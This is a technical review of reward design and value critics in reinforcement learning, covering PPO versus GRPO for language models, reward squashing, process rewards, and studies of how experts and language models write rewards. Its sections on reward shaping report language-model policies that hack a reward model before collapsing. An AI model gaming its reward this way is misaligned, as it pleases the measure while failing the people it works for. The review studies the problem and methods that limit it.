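Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, was trained on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer. To estimate the true values, 64 answers were each cut off at 19 points, and the policy generated 128 to 256 continuations from each point. The share of successful continuations often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points, but the critic's estimates hardly changed, and sometimes changed in the wrong direction. As training went on, the critic got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, while its estimates varied less within each answer.

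The researchers also trained critics on FrozenLake mazes of different sizes, where they could compare the critics' estimates with the true values. With the same training settings, the estimates were smoother and less accurate for larger mazes.

They suggest two causes. With λ at 1, every token in an answer has the same training target, the final reward R. For an answer with T tokens, estimates vₜ and average estimate v̄, the critic's loss splits into

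(1/T) Σ(vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ(vₜ − v̄)²

The last term penalises any variation within the answer, but averaged over enough answers, the squared error is still lowest when each estimate equals the true chance of success. However, a long partial answer almost never occurs twice, so the training data contain one outcome for each, and the critic has to learn the variation by comparing different texts.

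The other proposed cause is that neighbouring states differ by a single token. The critic represents them almost identically, so their updates point in nearly the same direction and make their value estimates more similar.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues train the critic at only three points in each answer, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, and add a fourth at 95% in long answers. They leave the reward, the policy's objective and the critic's targets unchanged. At the three main points, the critic's squared error fell by 36%, 11% and 21%. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

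| Model | PPO | GRPO | PPO with the sparse critic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |

For the smaller model, changing only the critic's loss raised accuracy by eight percentage points. The reason for the gain is less certain than the gain itself. Choosing three points at random limits the variance penalty to three estimates, just as the fixed points do, but accuracy was only 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. Spacing the points evenly and covering the end of the answer both seem to be essential. Without the point at 95%, accuracy was 44.1% and the model repeated itself far more often.

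### Values that are hard to compute in one pass

Shan and colleagues argue that critics err partly because they can't represent the correct values, which better training can't fix. An ordinary critic reads a partial answer and outputs a number after one pass through a fixed number of layers. In some tasks, computing the value is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and computer scientists widely believe that a single such pass can't solve all of these problems. Adding width or parameters doesn't remove the limit, but letting the critic write out intermediate steps does. Like the earlier results on simple tasks with complicated value functions, this argument concerns the worst case.

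Shan and colleagues froze Qwen3-8B-Base so that the policy would not change, then trained critics to predict its success from partial solutions. The critics had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with ten runs per size. Ordinary critics had similar errors at every size, and their results varied sharply between runs. The researchers then trained generative critics, which reason in words before giving a score from 0 to 10. These critics had lower errors at every size, improved as they got larger, and varied less between runs.

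The generative critics also differed in that they first learned from reasoning written by GPT-5, and their prompts stated the policy's size and recent average reward. Removing the information about the policy raised the squared error only slightly, from 0.051 to 0.058. Predicting how often a particular model will complete a solution is a different task from judging whether the solution looks sound, and GPT-5 itself did much worse at it, with an error of 0.129 even when it had the information about the policy.

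The ranking of values matters more than their exact size for choosing between actions. When Shan and colleagues tested critics on picking the best of eight possible next segments, the ordinary critic succeeded 20% of the time and the generative one 33%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The effect on the trained policy was smaller. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9% with the generative critic, 50.4% with VC-PPO and 50.2% with GRPO. Each training iteration with the generative critic required about 2.1 times the computing resources of standard PPO.

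### Telling the critic the answer

A less resource-intensive way to simplify the critic's task is to give it information that the policy lacks. The policy gradient stays unbiased at λ = 1 as long as this information doesn't depend on the token being evaluated, given the text before it. A reference solution meets this condition, as do other answers to the same prompt and their scores, but the outcome of the answer that contains the token does not.

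Venkatraman and colleagues compared a group average, an ordinary critic and a privileged critic on three kinds of task, using a language model with 4 billion parameters. The privileged critic led to the highest reward in every setting, with the largest gain in Sudoku, where the policy fills in one cell per turn. To judge a partly filled grid, an ordinary critic has to work out whether the remaining cells can still be completed, which amounts to solving much of the puzzle. The privileged critic is given the solution and only has to compare the grid with it. The ordinary critic did worse than the group average in Sudoku, so the same reward was harder to learn from with this critic than without one.

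The researchers also tried a mixture of the group average and the ordinary critic. The critic's weight starts at zero, then rises and falls with how well the critic has predicted recent rewards. The mixture beat the ordinary critic in all four tasks they tested. The weight ended up highest in Sudoku, even though training with the critic alone had gone worst there. Their explanation is that a poor critic early in training holds the policy back, and the harm builds up over training. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' Sokoban experiments.

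### Batch size decides whether a critic pays

The studies so far disagree about whether PPO or GRPO is better. Wei and colleagues offer a reason in a comparison from November 2026, with more than 1,200 training runs. They describe each method by two numbers. The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between the method's average update and the true policy gradient, so 1 means the right direction. The noise scale ν measures how much the updates vary around their average. With B sampled episodes per update, the expected cosine is approximately

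c/√(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch reduces the noise but can't correct the average direction. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 episodes per update, the expected cosine is 0.57 for PPO and 0.30 for GRPO. With 10,000 episodes, it is 0.80 for PPO and 0.95 for GRPO. The two cosines are equal at 1,500 episodes.

Wei and colleagues varied the reliance on the critic by setting λ = 1 − 1/(αH), where H is the number of steps in an episode, and changing α. At the first step of a long episode, the final reward has almost no direct weight when α is 0.1 and a weight of about one half when α is 1.5. The tasks were two simulated control problems (a pendulum and a running robot called HalfCheetah), single-answer mathematics problems, and jobs an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. The table shows the batch size from which GRPO performed as well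 or better.

| Task | Steps | Heavy reliance on the critic (α = 0.1) | Light reliance (α = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum | 25 | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 | GRPO leads at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | GRPO leads from 4,096 | PPO still leads at 65,536 |
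| HalfCheetah | 200 | Level from 256 | PPO still leads at 65,536 |
| Mathematics | – | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
| Terminal jobs | – | Not tested | Level at 2,048 |

In mathematics, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with batches of 4 and 16. In the terminal tasks it led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, though these figures come from one training run per setting. PPO with 128 episodes per update matched GRPO with 512 and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 episodes per update the two methods performed equally well, and GRPO needed 18% to 29% less computation.

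Direct measurements in the control problems support the explanation. GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah as episodes grew from 5 to 200 steps. In HalfCheetah, the PPO versions had lower alignment than GRPO, and alignment fell more during training in the versions that relied most on the critic. The critics in these experiments had privileged information, so a comparison with ordinary critics might favour GRPO at smaller batches.

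### Squashing the reward

All of those experiments kept the reward and changed the learner. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, changed the reward instead. Scores from a reward model have no upper limit, and the researchers argue that very large ones both invite hacking and make the critic's targets hard to fit. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), gives the policy

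sigmoid(r − r_ref)

where r is the score of its answer and r_ref is the score of an answer to the same prompt by the model as it was before reinforcement learning. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the probability that people prefer the new answer, according to the reward model. Training starts with a difference near 0, where the sigmoid is steepest. Raising the difference from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004.

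For the critic, Fu and colleagues prove that if every reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². This bound is of little use in their experiments, where γ was 0.999, because it comes to one million. A simpler argument gives a much tighter bound of 0.25 on the variance of the sigmoid's output, since that output lies between 0 and 1. Both arguments apply equally to any other reward with the same limits.

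PAR keeps the ranking of answers to a prompt, but it still changes the optimal policy a great deal because training also penalises drift from the starting model. If two answers score 5 and 10 above the reference, and the penalty weight is 0.005, as in Fu and colleagues' work, the original reward multiplies the optimal odds in favour of the second answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰. PAR multiplies them by about 3.8. The sigmoid may help the critic, but it also removes nearly all the incentive to raise an already high score.

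### Hacking and collapse

The reward model's score can be used to distinguish these two effects. If the score rises while independent judges like the answers less, the policy is learning what the reward model rewards, and the fault is in the reward. If the score falls, the policy is getting worse by the standard it was trained on, so something has gone wrong in the learning process.

When Fu and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B with PPO on the original scores, it showed reward hacking from about step 1,600 to step 2,500, as the score rose while the win rate against the starting model fell. Then both the score and the win rate collapsed. With PAR, the win rate stayed above 60%. Gemma2-9B also went through hacking and then collapse without PAR, and its win rate fell to zero. Gemma2-2B showed hacking, while Qwen3-4B-Base was stable with either reward.

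The researchers repeated the comparison with A2C, which has a critic, and GRPO, which doesn't. They also trained each model with direct preference optimisation, but only as a reference, because that method has no reward to reshape. With A2C, both Gemma models collapsed under the original reward and remained stable with PAR, while Llama was stable under both. With GRPO, no model collapsed and the differences were smaller. Llama's final win rates were about 62% with PAR and 52% with the original reward, while Qwen's were 81% and 84%.

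This pattern supports the view that PAR helps most when value estimates become unstable, but doesn't prove it, because GRPO both removes the critic and normalises the scores. A critic can't explain the Llama result with GRPO, where the win rate fell while the score kept rising. At least part of PAR's benefit therefore comes from limiting reward hacking.

An experiment with Gemma2-2B on another dataset supports the same conclusion. After one pass through the data with PPO, the length-adjusted win rate against the starting model was 0.1% with the original scores and 70.8% with PAR. Subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation keeps the critic's targets at a moderate size, but the win rate was 0.03%, so a moderate reward scale was evidently not enough to prevent the failure. Rescaling scores to between 0 and 1 by their running minimum and maximum achieved 67.0%. Fu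 and colleagues also found that PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit was to keep the policy good for longer, which makes it less important to stop training at exactly the right time.

### Process rewards as shaping

A designer can also give rewards partway through an answer. Yang and colleagues' survey describes some process reward models that learn from human judgments of each reasoning step, and others that score a step by how often continuations from it succeed.

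For language models, it is easy to check whether such rewards are safe. With γ = 1, an answer's return is its outcome reward plus the sum of its step rewards. If that sum is the same for every complete answer to a prompt, the process reward can't change which answer is best. A partial answer can be reached only by writing its tokens in order, so any step reward that depends only on the text so far and passes this check is potential-based shaping with a potential of 0 at the end. Return redistribution is safe for a related reason.

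Adding 0.1 for every valid step to a reward of 1 for a correct answer can make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. A right answer in four steps earns 1.4, and a wrong answer with 15 valid steps earns 1.5, so the policy does better by padding. Step rewards based on the estimated chance of success can have the same problem, depending on how they are calculated. If each step's reward is the estimate itself, longer answers collect more. If it is the change in the estimate, and the designer sets the estimate to 0 at the end, every answer to a prompt collects the same total from the step rewards, however inaccurate the estimates are.

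*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) takes step rewards from Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, and Lean reports which ones contain errors. Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first faulty one score −0.05, and that tactic and all later ones score −0.1. Kim and Yun subtract the group's success rate from these scores and add the result to the GRPO advantage at the first token of each tactic.

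If one proof in a group of four succeeds, the extra terms are 0.75 for tactics in the successful proof, −0.30 for sound tactics in the others, and −0.35 for the rest. The scheme still discourages sound tactics in failed proofs almost as strongly as faulty ones. Its advantage is clearest when all four proofs fail, because the step scores still favour tactics before the error over those after it, while ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal.

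The gains were modest. The table shows the share of theorems that STP-Lean, a model with 7 billion parameters, proved in 64 attempts.

| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Steps only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Outcome and steps | 59.2% | 19.0% |

The standard deviations ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 points. The combined reward helped on MiniF2F but made no difference on ProofNet, and training on step rewards without the outcome gave results no better than the original model's.

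Lean reliably checks whether a proof step is valid, but not whether it brings the proof closer to completion. In one failed proof, of an Olympiad problem about an unknown function, the trained model substituted nine pairs of numbers into the equation, simplified the results and called an automatic procedure that couldn't handle the problem. Only the last tactic received the larger penalty, because the earlier ones were valid, even though they were also useless.

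Kim and Yun relate their scores to potential-based shaping, with the chance of completing the proof as the ideal potential. They note that the scores of any single proof can be written as changes in some potential, but they don't claim that the optimum is guaranteed. It isn't, because a successful proof with ten tactics collects 10 and one with two tactics collects 2, so no single potential fits both. A learner that maximised the sum would have an incentive to pad its proofs. Kim and Yun's method weakens this incentive by crediting each tactic only with its own score, and the average length of proofs stayed stable during training.

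### A better critic or a denser reward

Shan and colleagues prefer better critics to process rewards. They argue that a critic's estimates serve as a baseline and leave the expected objective unchanged, while a process reward becomes part of the objective. They add that process reward models are highly prone to hacking, but they offer no experiment on this point.

The argument about critics holds fully only at λ = 1, the setting Shan and colleagues used. At lower values, the policy earns credit for reaching text that the critic overrates, so an error in the critic acts like an error in the reward until training corrects it. The low alignment that Wei and colleagues measured under heavy reliance on the critic is this kind of bias.

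The argument about process rewards applies only to those that fail the check on totals. If a process reward is the change in a potential Φ, the rewards after any token add up to the final outcome minus Φ of the current text. This sum equals PPO's advantage at λ = 1 with Φ as the critic. Good estimates of the chance of success therefore produce the same updates whether a designer uses them as a critic or as a shaping reward.

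The results of step-by-step checks such as Lean's can also be an input to the critic instead of part of the reward. Lean's reports on the tactics already written meet the condition for privileged information, because they don't depend on the next token. The critic could then learn from outcomes how much a valid step is worth, and nine valid but useless substitutions would earn no credit unless they made success more likely.

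## Observed practice: how ease of learning enters reward design

Most designers develop rewards by trial and error. They write one, train an agent on it, watch the result and revise. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward this way. A revision can improve the agent's behaviour because the new reward is closer to the goal, or because this particular agent learns more easily from it. The designer sees only the behaviour, so a reward can become less correct without anyone noticing.

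### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving agents. Thirteen clearly used reward shaping, and two more arguably did. Shaping means rewarding behaviour that usually helps, as well as outcomes. Some reward functions gave the car credit for staying near the centre of its lane, and one penalised every lane change, which discourages a car from moving away from someone behaving erratically.

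The researchers studied ten of the papers closely, and eight of these had shaped rewards. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping preserved the optimal policy, as potential-based shaping does. One reported that its racing car took poor lines through bends, partly because the reward kept the car in the middle of the track. Eight of the ten teams explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error.

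A simple test exposed more serious errors. Almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than have it crash halfway through a drive. Nine of the ten rewards allowed this comparison, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox shows how this happens. If a car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 for crashing, the drive scores 3 and the parked car scores 0.

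The other two rewards passed this test but allowed far too much risk. One gave 1 for crossing an intersection and −10 for a collision, with a small penalty per step. If we ignore that penalty, a car that crashes once in every 11 trips scores the same as one that stays parked. Knox and colleagues estimate that a car could crash 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 and still be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine rewards.

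A small collision penalty may make driving easier to learn, because a heavy one can teach an unskilled agent to stay parked, and then it never learns to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves, so that the reward is correct by the end of training. Their review analysed reward formulas without training any agents, so it found flaws in the rewards but did not measure how much those flaws sped up learning.

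### Rewards tuned to one learner

Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward that suits one learner also suits others. In their task, Hungry Thirsty, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many of an episode's 200 steps as possible.

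A reward for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table gives the task's own measure in this form and five other rewards from the study.

| Reward | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry only | Thirsty only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task measure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best for Q-learning, γ = 0.99 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best for Q-learning, γ = 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
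| Good at γ = 0.8, poor at 0.99 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Good with DDQN, poor with A2C | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Participant 25's submission | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |

The researchers trained tabular Q-learning on 5,196 such rewards, with ten runs of 2,000 episodes for each reward and setting, and ranked the rewards by the number of steps without hunger. The rankings barely agreed across settings. Their correlation (where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) was 0.04 to 0.12 between pairs of discount factors and 0.11 between two learning rates. In 1,000 further runs, agents trained on the reward in the fourth row averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99.

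The comparisons between discount factors mix correctness with learnability, because correctness depends on the discount factor. Correctness doesn't depend on the learning rate, so the disagreement between learning rates must come from the learning process or from chance. Chance also lowers the correlations, since each score averages only ten runs.

The next comparison covered Q-learning and three deep methods: PPO, A2C and DDQN (a variant of DQN). It used 107 expert-written rewards, all correct at least when the food and water were close together. The correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The reward in the fifth row scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap shrank, as expected for a pair chosen because it was extreme, but remained large.

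Some of the best rewards gave up no correctness. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the task measure itself. For Q-learning at a discount factor of 0.99, the best of the 5,196 rewards was the task measure multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05. Because every episode has the same length, this change does not affect the ranking of policies. The resulting small penalty for hunger may have encouraged exploration, much as a step penalty does in a corridor.

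### Thirty experts at work

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards for this task. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and earned a $10 bonus if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 struggled with a 6-by-6 grid, so the other 18 worked on a 4-by-4 one.

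Every available algorithm could learn from the task measure, yet 97% of the participants shaped their rewards. The researchers compared the best policy under each submitted reward with the best policy under the task measure. They found that 25 of the 30 rewards were correct when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were correct when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the experts had submitted a reward that made the wrong behaviour optimal in some version of a very simple task.

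The main cause was that people judged each state separately, and 83% of them set the numbers by asking how good it was to be in each state. Participant 25 gave the best state 1, the worst −1, and "hungry only" 0.3, which was higher than "thirsty only". These are reasonable ratings, but an agent adds up rewards over time. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the small grid. If the agent doesn't become thirsty on the way, it earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 walking to the food. It then earns about 10 from eating before thirst returns, and loses 9 walking back hungry and thirsty. The trip takes 28 steps and earns about 3.7. An agent that stays at the water and drinks earns 8.4 in the same time, or nearly 5 even if it is thirsty a tenth of the time, so the best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat.

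Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still gave that state a reward of 0.5. With the food and water in opposite corners, the best policy was to stay hungry.

To look for overfitting, the researchers examined the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easiest layout. They retrained standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C on every reward these participants had tried. They called a submission overfitted if, with at least one algorithm, another of the participant's rewards produced over 20,000 more steps without hunger across 5,000 episodes. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had overfitted. One participant gave up a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for another that scored 1,031. The largest number in the second reward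 was 100, compared with 1 in the first, so the difference in scale may partly explain the lower score.

This standard is loose because the threshold is only four steps per 200-step episode, and a participant with four rewards had several chances to exceed it. The test also leaves out the participant's own algorithm and settings. It shows that experts often chose rewards that transferred poorly to other learners, but it is weaker evidence that they had tuned those rewards to their own algorithms and settings.

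Later studies gave designers feedback on correctness alone. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, 11 practitioners chose between rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They were 41% more successful at choosing rewards that trained good agents when they saw a score for how well each reward's ranking of behaviour matched an expert's. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 others to tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All 11 saw the returns of recorded landings that an expert had compared in pairs, and six also saw the agreement score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. In the group of five, the standard error was as large as the mean, which implies that nearly all of the success came from one person.

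These gains suggest that many poor results in practice come from incorrect rewards. Participants in the landing study still adjusted the weights 44 times on average with the agreement score, compared with 50 times without it.

### Learned rewards that fail to train a new agent

A reward model learned from preferences can also become fitted to one agent. Commonly, an agent trains on the current reward model while people compare clips of its behaviour, and their answers update the model. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call this agent the sampler. They froze the finished reward model and used it to train a new agent, the relearner, from scratch. They simulated the preferences from a known reward, so they could score both agents against that reward.

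In one experiment with the running robot HalfCheetah, every reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons, but the sampler's total training varied from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each amount, McKinney and colleagues trained ten reward models and five relearners per model. Samplers performed better with more training, but the relearners performed worse. A skilled sampler spends most of its time running well, so nearly all the comparisons at 8 million steps were between good runs. The researchers suggest that the reward model therefore learned little about the poor behaviour that a new agent starts with.

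The researchers found a clearer cause in a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. The samplers mostly stayed there, so the reward models had little data on the other room and sometimes gave its squares very high scores. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. Slow learning can't explain these failures, because the researchers calculated a near-optimal policy for each learned reward directly. The rewards were incorrect in places the sampler seldom visited. Averaging five networks shrank the false high scores, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler.

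The HalfCheetah result is harder to interpret because the reward may have made the wrong behaviour optimal, or it may have given too little guidance to an agent that started from random movements. The effect also didn't appear in a 10-by-10 grid, where extra sampler training eventually increased the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards, but the relearners did not get worse.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the retraining test on flawed rewards that its method had corrected. New agents trained on the corrected rewards did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance declined when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends retraining for the same number of steps as in the repair, so a repaired reward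 may work only under the training conditions used to repair it.

### Rewards written by language models

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward functions that language models write as code. It tests them mainly in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds with sparse rewards. In the DoorKey task, for example, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward function, and a PPO agent trained on it for a 500-episode trial. Automatic checks then described possible faults, and the model revised its code up to three times. The table shows average success rates over ten runs.

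| Task | No shaping | One attempt | With revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8-by-8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did better with no shaping than with the language model's rewards.

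One of the most damaging faults was what Wang and colleagues call reward flooding. One reward for DoorKey gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, stepping forward forever yields a return of up to 2, while reaching the goal in MiniGrid yields at most 1. This reward was therefore incorrect as well as unhelpful. Another common fault was misreading the environment's interface, such as treating the code for "turn left" as a direction of travel. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent, which is a failure of learnability.

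Revision often fixed these faults. In one DoorKey run, the first reward function rewarded the agent at every step for holding the key, and 29% of trial episodes succeeded. The language model removed that term, tried several bonuses for exploring, and ended with one-time bonuses and a penalty for standing still. The final agent succeeded 99% of the time.

Diagnosis explains only part of the improvement. When the language model saw the trial results but no description of faults, success fell to 68.6% in DoorKey and 11.5% in KeyCorridor. A general list of common mistakes, with no diagnosis of the specific reward, raised it to 87.6% and 70.7%. Wang and colleagues then included the same advice and a full description of the interface in the first request, and tested three language models on both tasks. Revision changed success by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences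 was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For the same number of training episodes, diagnosis worked about as well as a search that tried two rewards, selected the one with better results, tried two revisions and kept the best reward.

The checks could also do harm. One rule triggered a warning of reward hacking whenever reward was high and success was low. Walking and running tasks have no success criterion, so the recorded success rate was always zero and the warning appeared every time. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

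The best reward can change during training, too. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHyVE*, copied a partly trained agent, trained each copy briefly on a different candidate reward, and ranked the rewards by the results. In a task where a simulated robot arm opens a cabinet, the rankings were unreliable while the agent was weak. Agents that trained throughout on a reward faithful to the task reached a peak success rate of 0.215 and finished at 0.022. A short warm-up on a dense reward raised these figures to 0.389 and 0.163, but a warm-up twice as long raised them only to 0.233 and 0.089. With rewards written by language models, the short warm-up raised the peak from 0.145 to 0.207 in one set of candidates and from 0.211 to 0.639 in another. Results varied widely between runs, and no fixed schedule was best for every set.

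### The same hints as a potential

In these studies, designers accepted less correct rewards in the hope of faster learning. The studies don't establish that this tradeoff was necessary. Establishing that would require training the same agents with the same hints in a form that preserves the optimal policy.

That form is easy to construct for Hungry Thirsty, because a rating of how good it is to be in a state is a natural potential, though a poor reward. Participant 25's four numbers could serve as the potential, with the shaping term added to the task measure and the potential set to 0 at the end of the episode. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stayed hungry at the water would then receive 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.003 per step instead of 0.3, and eating would remain optimal. An experiment would be needed to tell whether agents would also learn faster this way.

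Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose a similar method in which a language model sets subgoals and scores the agent's progress on the current one. The scores serve as the potential. In a three-state problem, even misleading potentials up to 20 times as large as the reward left the best policy unchanged. But the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy fails when the subgoal changes, because the published formula scores a state by the old subgoal when the agent enters it and by the new one when the agent leaves. The two terms no longer cancel, so an agent that completes one subgoal with a score of 1 and begins the next at 0 keeps a bonus of nearly 1. Using the new subgoal for both terms would restore the guarantee. Hounwanou and colleagues leave the effect on learning speed to later work.

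Wu and colleagues tested one form of potential-based shaping in the cabinet task. After the short warm-up on a dense reward, they switched to the faithful reward and added shaping, with the old critic's values as the potential. Peak success was 0.314 and final success 0.036, compared with 0.389 and 0.163 when they switched without shaping. The critic had learned its values from the dense reward, so those values may have been a poor guide to the faithful one.

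## Should a reward specification also be optimised for the learner?

Designers who add hints to a reward often accept a slightly incorrect reward so that the system learns faster. Some researchers consider this good engineering. Others would provide the help outside the reward, or would reject any loss of correctness. A few argue that the choice also affects what an AI system comes to value.

### Two rewards for the corridor

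In the four-square corridor, a designer can choose between the goal reward, which is faithful but sparse, and a dense reward that adds 0.3 for every step towards the goal, including the last one. The dense reward is nearly faithful, because stepping towards the goal is still the best action at distances 2, 3 and 4. But at distance 1, entering the goal gives a return of 1.3 and ends the episode, while stepping away and back forever gives 0.9 × 0.3/(1 − 0.81), or about 1.42. An agent that follows the optimal policy for this reward therefore never reaches the goal. A bonus below about 0.27 would have made the reward correct.

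The better choice depends on the agent. Suppose it has a map, adds up the discounted rewards of each plan of a fixed length, takes the first step of the best plan and then plans again. It breaks ties by tossing a coin. The table shows the average number of steps it needs to get from the wall to the goal.

| Steps the agent looks ahead | Goal reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
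| 3 | 5 | never arrives |
| 4 | 4 | never arrives |

An agent that looks one or two steps ahead does well with the dense reward because it can't see far enough to find the flaw. An agent that looks three steps ahead finds that stepping away, coming back and then entering the goal is worth 1.32, compared with 1.30 for entering at once. After it steps away and returns, it makes the same calculation and steps away again.

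### Judging a reward by its results

If the designer knows that the agent will only look one step ahead, the dense reward is better. This is the argument for treating a reward as a tool, chosen for the behaviour it produces in a particular learner.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, took the idea from evolution, which selects animals for reproductive success but gives them other things to pursue, such as food and play. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, applied it to designers. There are now two rewards. The designer's reward measures how well the agent has done, and the agent's reward is the one it learns from. The designer looks for

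R* = argmax over R in 𝓡 of E[U(h)], where h ∼ M⟨G(R)⟩

Here 𝓡 is the set of rewards the designer is willing to consider, and M⟨G(R)⟩ stands for agent G learning from reward R in environment M. This produces a history h, and U(h) is the return of h under the designer's reward. If 𝓡 includes the designer's own reward, the best choice can't do worse than that reward, because the designer could have picked it.

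Singh and colleagues tested the idea on an early version of the Hungry Thirsty task, with food and water in random corners of a grid. They measured fitness as the number of steps without hunger in a life of 75,000 steps, so drinking did not directly increase fitness. They tried 3,240 rewards. The best one gave −0.01 to an agent that was only hungry and −0.05 to one that was also thirsty. Every reward that beat the best reward that ignored thirst did so with a penalty for thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties helped. Some rewards made quenching thirst so attractive that the agents rarely ate.

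In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait task, the best reward for the learner can reverse the designer's preferences. An agent can eat worms where it finds them, for a designer's reward of 0.04 each, or carry a worm around some barriers to a pond and eat a fish, for a reward of 1. A Q-learning agent needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward was positive for eating worms and negative for eating fish, because an agent that learned to fish would have had too little time left to benefit. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favoured fish and penalised worms. Agents that learned from the designer's reward, shifted by whatever constant worked best, switched to fishing only when their lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

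The benefit comes from the agent's limits. An agent that found the best policy under the designer's reward could not do better by learning from a different reward. Sorg showed this with a planning agent that searched for worms in dead-end corridors and sometimes had to look eight steps ahead to find one. Agents that looked fewer than eight steps ahead did better with a bonus for actions they hadn't taken recently. For agents that looked at least eight steps ahead, the designer's reward was already optimal.

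Training an agent on every candidate reward is expensive, so a designer may want to predict which reward will help. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a direct measure, which is how good the learner's policy will be after one update with the reward. For a simple policy-gradient learner, they derive an approximation that doesn't require the update. In its shortest form, informativeness is the average, over the states and actions that the learner visits, of

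w(s) × π(a|s) × [A(s, a) − mean A in s] × [R(s, a) − mean R in s]

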